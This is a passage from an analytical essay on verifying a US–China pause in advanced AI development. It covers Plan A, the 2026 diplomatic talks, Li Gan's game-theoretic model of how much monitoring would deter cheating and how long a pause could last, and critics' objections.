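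For now, the risk of exposing secrets outweighs the expense of monitoring. No government has good reason to let a rival's equipment into its most valuable data centres based on designs that nobody has built. But the risk is partly due to a lack of engineering work, and more money can reduce it, much as the chemical inspectors' restricted instruments protected trade secrets but cost more. Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants made in 2024 for one of the main families of monitoring devices, and expected another $2–10 million for related work after 2025 announcements. The 1% charge would raise more than that total in a day.

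Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months, and hostile testing by experts from both countries to cost more. Suppose a full programme of building and attacking prototypes cost $100 million. If it had a one in ten chance of enabling an agreement worth $10 billion, its expected gain would be $1 billion. The programme would also be useful if the attacks succeeded, because governments would learn that the designs leaked information before they trusted those designs with a real model.

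## A verified pause between the United States and China

One of the most ambitious proposed uses of these monitoring methods is to verify a pause in which the United States and China would both stop developing more capable AI for several years. The best-known version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which appeared in July 2026. The plan, whose authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction.

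In the plan, the two countries make a deal in 2029 and then raise the permitted level of AI together. In 2035 they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, use those systems to study how to build stronger ones safely, and resume in 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan, describes the verification in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Auditors from both countries would watch the chip factories, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and think the monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop.

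Other calls to slow down followed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The standard objection is that a country that restrains its own companies may let its rival take the lead, which is why Plan A starts with a deal between the United States and China.

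### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are discussing steps on AI that are much smaller than a verified pause. In September they announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which differ mainly because the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

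Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump reportedly said both leaders wanted regulations, yet at the Asia-Pacific summit that week he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

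As of the end of November, the announced steps did not limit AI development or require inspectors. They cost almost nothing to verify because neither country gives up anything by taking part. Under a pause, however, a country that kept its promise could fall behind one that didn't.

### The condition for a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring a pause would need and how much the two countries would be willing to pay for. Gan models a leader and a follower that can each pause or secretly continue, with each country's payoff depending on what both do.

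| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | C (cooperation) = 2.5 | S (waiting) = 0.6 |
| **The country advances** | T (unanswered breakout) = 3.2 | R (race) = 1.0 |

C here is the value of cooperating before paying for monitoring, whereas in the total test it is the cost of verification. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, because it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both paused.

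Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore has a 90% chance of receiving 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its share of control), minus 0.2, which gives an expected payoff of 2.5.

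He measures monitoring by how often it would expose a secret programme. At an intensity of m, inspectors would make m discoveries a month on average, so 0.1 means one in ten months. The response window, w, is how many months a country has to discover and answer a secret advance before it is too late. If inspectors find the programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheat gets only the race payoff. The chance that they miss it throughout the window is e^(−mw), so a cheat can expect

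e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Both countries pay for monitoring whether or not they cheat, so its cost does not affect this choice. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the expected result is no better than C. Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

The other limit is what the countries will pay. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, it signs only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as racing after it has paid, so that C − ηm ≥ R. The most monitoring it will accept is therefore

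m ≤ (C − R)/η

A pause is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter both countries is no more than either will accept. This is close to the total test, with C − R as the gain from agreement and ηm as the cost of verification. The total test also subtracts the remaining risk of cheating, which Gan's condition omits because nobody in the model cheats once cheating no longer benefits them. A government that is less confident in deterrence should subtract that risk too.

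Game theorists have studied inspection for decades. Gan cites work by Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and others on how quickly inspectors must detect a violation and what deters one. He adds a link between the price of deterrence and the time a rival would need to catch up.

### Why a one-in-three chance of detection is enough

In Gan's main example, the response window is 12 months and η is 27. The natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, so deterrence requires 0.383/12, or about 0.032, discoveries a month. The countries will pay for up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056, a month. The required rate is below this limit, so a pause is possible, but monitoring costs 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 each country gains from cooperating.

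At that intensity, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme within the year. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. Escaping detection would raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while being caught would lower it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 balances a 32% chance of losing 1.5.

A government might cheat anyway, because it values control more than Gan assumes or thinks its programme is unusually easy to hide, and it would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries a month and cost 5.2, more than three times the gain from the pause. Even if the countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, they would catch a cheat only 49% of the time.

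The example falls far short of the high confidence that the American standard of "adequate" verification required. A government could still reasonably sign, but it would have to tell its legislature that a determined cheat would probably succeed. It would also have to prepare for that possibility, or the treaty would create false confidence.

### How the window shrinks

The 12-month window comes from a model of AI progress in which the follower starts six months behind. At first, the follower makes about 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods and the rest through its own research. It has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project estimates.

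During a pause, both countries keep installing chips. In the example, their computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. That only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that started a year later could work twice as fast. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the follower would need less time to close it.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
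|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, a pause with enough monitoring is worth less to both countries than racing, which is worth 1.0. Both start to prefer racing after month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

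The date depends heavily on η, the price of monitoring. If η is halved, the pause remains possible through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If η doubles, the countries can afford only 0.028 discoveries a month, which is less than they need on the first day, so they never agree.

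The length of the pause also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its research after a discovery. If restarting took one month, the pause would last only until month 14.8, and if it took two months, only until month 10.9. Keeping a research team ready to restart might therefore be a cheaper way to extend a pause than adding inspectors.

In this model, freezing the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking. But the freeze would impose a cost of restraint, possibly a large one, because both countries would lose everything else they could have done with the new chips.

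### How much a longer pause buys

Gan also simulates the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. These simulations use the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, which are much higher than the game's.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
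| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

On these figures, a 12-month agreement reduces the risk by only two percentage points more than the leader could by pausing alone. The agreement still has strategic value, because pausing alone would use up the leader's whole lead. It needs little monitoring to stop the follower from overtaking, because the leader will restart before the follower can catch up.

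Verification becomes more valuable in the second year, when extending the pause lowers the risk from 27% to 7%. Extending it through the third year lowers the risk by about another five percentage points, and through the fourth by less than one. A pause that ended around month 19 would have achieved much of the reduction, and these numbers would hardly justify large sacrifices to extend it to 48 months.

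They depend, however, on Gan's optimistic assumption that the first country to develop AI better than human scientists in every field can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race.

### When the rivals are closer

A follower with more computing power relies less on copying, so it catches up faster. If it were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

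The 12-month estimate may be too high. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A six-month window would require 0.064 discoveries a month, so Gan's example would fail from the start.

If the countries are level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. How long the pause lasts then depends on how large a lead is decisive. If progress equal to the first six months of full-speed development is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes the first 12 months' progress, the pause lasts until month 12.4. If the cheat has to complete the whole 18-month transition to AI better than any human scientist, the pause lasts until month 22.8.

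These cases fit Plan A better than the main example does, because the plan has the two countries raise their permitted level of AI together for years before they stop. Sharing progress may persuade China to join, but it also removes the lead that gives the United States time to respond.

If the model gives the leader 60% of the control instead of half, both in a contested race and when both countries pause, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the pause fails after month 2.9. This supports Friedman's argument in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject.

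### Adding safety research, and changing the risk

The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that cut lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and the pause lasts until month 25.5.

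The extra term is worth having if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. The increase may stay below that if inspectors can check the pause and the safety work on the same visits. But proving that researchers are doing useful safety work is harder than counting the chips they use, and Gan doesn't model that difficulty.

In the model, a greater danger can make a pause harder to agree on, because deterrence depends on the leader's threat to restart. When Gan uses the simulated 80% risk for a race, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than join one. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking the pause. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable. At the original price of monitoring, an agreement is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

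If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race carries a 28% chance. The leader would now be willing to restart development, but cooperation is worth less, so the countries won't pay for much monitoring. The pause lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### How far to trust the dates

The price of monitoring is the weakest number in the model. Gan chose η and the payoffs as illustrations, and says that no evidence guides his values for survival and control. In his example, monitoring uses up 57% of the gain from cooperation. A 1% charge on the big American technology companies' investment would raise about $21 billion over a three-year pause. If that were one country's monitoring bill, and it also came to 57% of the gain, the pause would be worth only about $37 billion to that country before paying for monitoring.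 A government that believed a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, as in the example, would surely value it more highly.

If money is the only cost, η is probably much too high. At a tenth of the price, the countries could maintain the pause until the response window fell to about three weeks. But this assumes that ten times as much monitoring finds a secret programme ten times as quickly, and nobody knows whether it would. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

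The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the harm that transparency could do to a country's security, which would make agreement harder. Suppose each unit of monitoring also exposed secrets, and that this harm could simply be added to η. The pause would be impossible from the start if the harm were about three-quarters as large as the cost of the monitoring itself. If η is really much lower in money terms, exposed secrets may account for most of the burden of monitoring.

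Gan may also make the pause look more fragile than it is by assuming that a cheating follower can use its whole national programme, including all the chips it adds during the pause. If inspectors had traced nearly every chip, a secret programme would have to rely on hidden ones. By Gan's equation for research, a project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power and no new chips would take about 12 years to make the progress that the leader could make in its first 12 months at full speed. It would take about eight years if it used all its chips for research instead of half. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project also thinks that hidden chips would take more than a decade to give a country a decisive advantage. This agreement offers only limited support, since Gan took much of his calibration from the same group.

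A good inventory of chips could therefore do more to preserve the window than frequent checks on how declared chips are used. It would not stop a country from expelling the inspectors and using all its chips, but the other side would know at once.

Overtaking may also matter less than Gan's payoffs imply. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a military or cyber operation.

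The leader might cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, the pause could end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

A pause could work when the condition holds, but the two governments might still not choose it. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race.

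Gan's paper is a single-author preprint that was new as of November 2026. He used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help derive the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked the results. The main formula is easy to verify by hand, but the dates also depend on his simulation. The dates are for a pause at AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, an earlier stage than the one at which Plan A would stop. They are best used to compare one version of an agreement with another, and month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast.

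### Critics of a verified pause

Some critics doubt that better monitoring would make an agreement easier to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. AI that can infer secrets from harmless-looking data speeds up the cycle. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the final treaty left out underground tests.

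Gan's condition doesn't account for this cycle, because he treats the amount of monitoring needed as something to calculate. But a legislature could refuse to ratify an agreement with a 32% chance of detecting violations, even if that chance was enough to deter them.

Daley considers a more limited bargain in which each country declares its large training runs in advance but continues developing AI. Each would avoid most of what it would lose by stopping, and a missed violation would do less harm because the other country would have kept developing AI too. The bargain wouldn't make verification much cheaper, since inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs, and it wouldn't give safety researchers more time. He thinks it could appeal to rivals who expect any lead to be temporary, but a leader that expects its advantage to last would have little reason to join.

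*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that Plan A lets each country destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down, but sets no procedure for settling disputes before then. A defender of Plan A replied that governments would have to handle disputes case by case, and that this would still be better than the present situation. The criticism is strong because deterrence depends on threats that a government would actually carry out. Restarting research is a more believable threat than starting mutual destruction over an ambiguous result.

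*Is it Actually a Deal?* also doubts that China would see a need for such intrusive inspections when it is only about eight months behind and leads in many other industries. The same reply concedes that this would weaken China's reason to join, but suggests it would make the United States more interested. The country that is losing has more reason to want a pause, so the best time for one may be when both fear losing.

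A further objection is that governments could use the monitoring equipment to read what people ask their AI systems. This would do very serious harm if most work and politics came to depend on AI, and none of Gan's payoffs includes that harm. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison with a surveillance state. That defence is convincing for a register of chips but weaker for equipment that records their traffic. Designs that give inspectors only fingerprints of the data would reduce the danger, if engineers can make them work.

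### What the stakes can justify

At the other extreme, some people think the danger justifies almost any sacrifice. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They accept that their proposed halt would delay useful technology, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and impose costs on industry, but they still consider it better than a race.

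On money alone, verifying a pause is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is anywhere near as large as advocates of the pause believe. Monitoring at $7 billion a year for five years would cost $35 billion. Even if extinction is counted as no worse than losing one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion, monitoring would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.035 percentage points. A sceptic who put the original risk at 1% could accept that monitoring would lower it by that much.

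The larger drawbacks of a long pause are harder to dismiss. It delays medical and economic benefits, and Astral Codex Ten adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime. High stakes can justify paying for verification that works, but they don't make hidden data centres easier to find, so each added measure must still pass the marginal test.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous a breakout would be for the country that attempted it. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone faces a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it believed the chance was above 34%, with everything else unchanged, breaking out would be worth less to it than cooperating, and it would keep the agreement without any monitoring. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone therefore need monitoring mainly because the other government may disagree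 or change its mind.

Evidence about the risk could both strengthen the case for a pause and reduce the need for verification. If tests convinced both governments that a breakout would endanger the country that attempted it, each would need less monitoring to trust the other. If the tests suggested the danger was small, a pause would be worth less, and both could do without one. The methods Bessent expects the two sides to compare could provide some of this evidence at little cost, without either country opening a data centre to the other.
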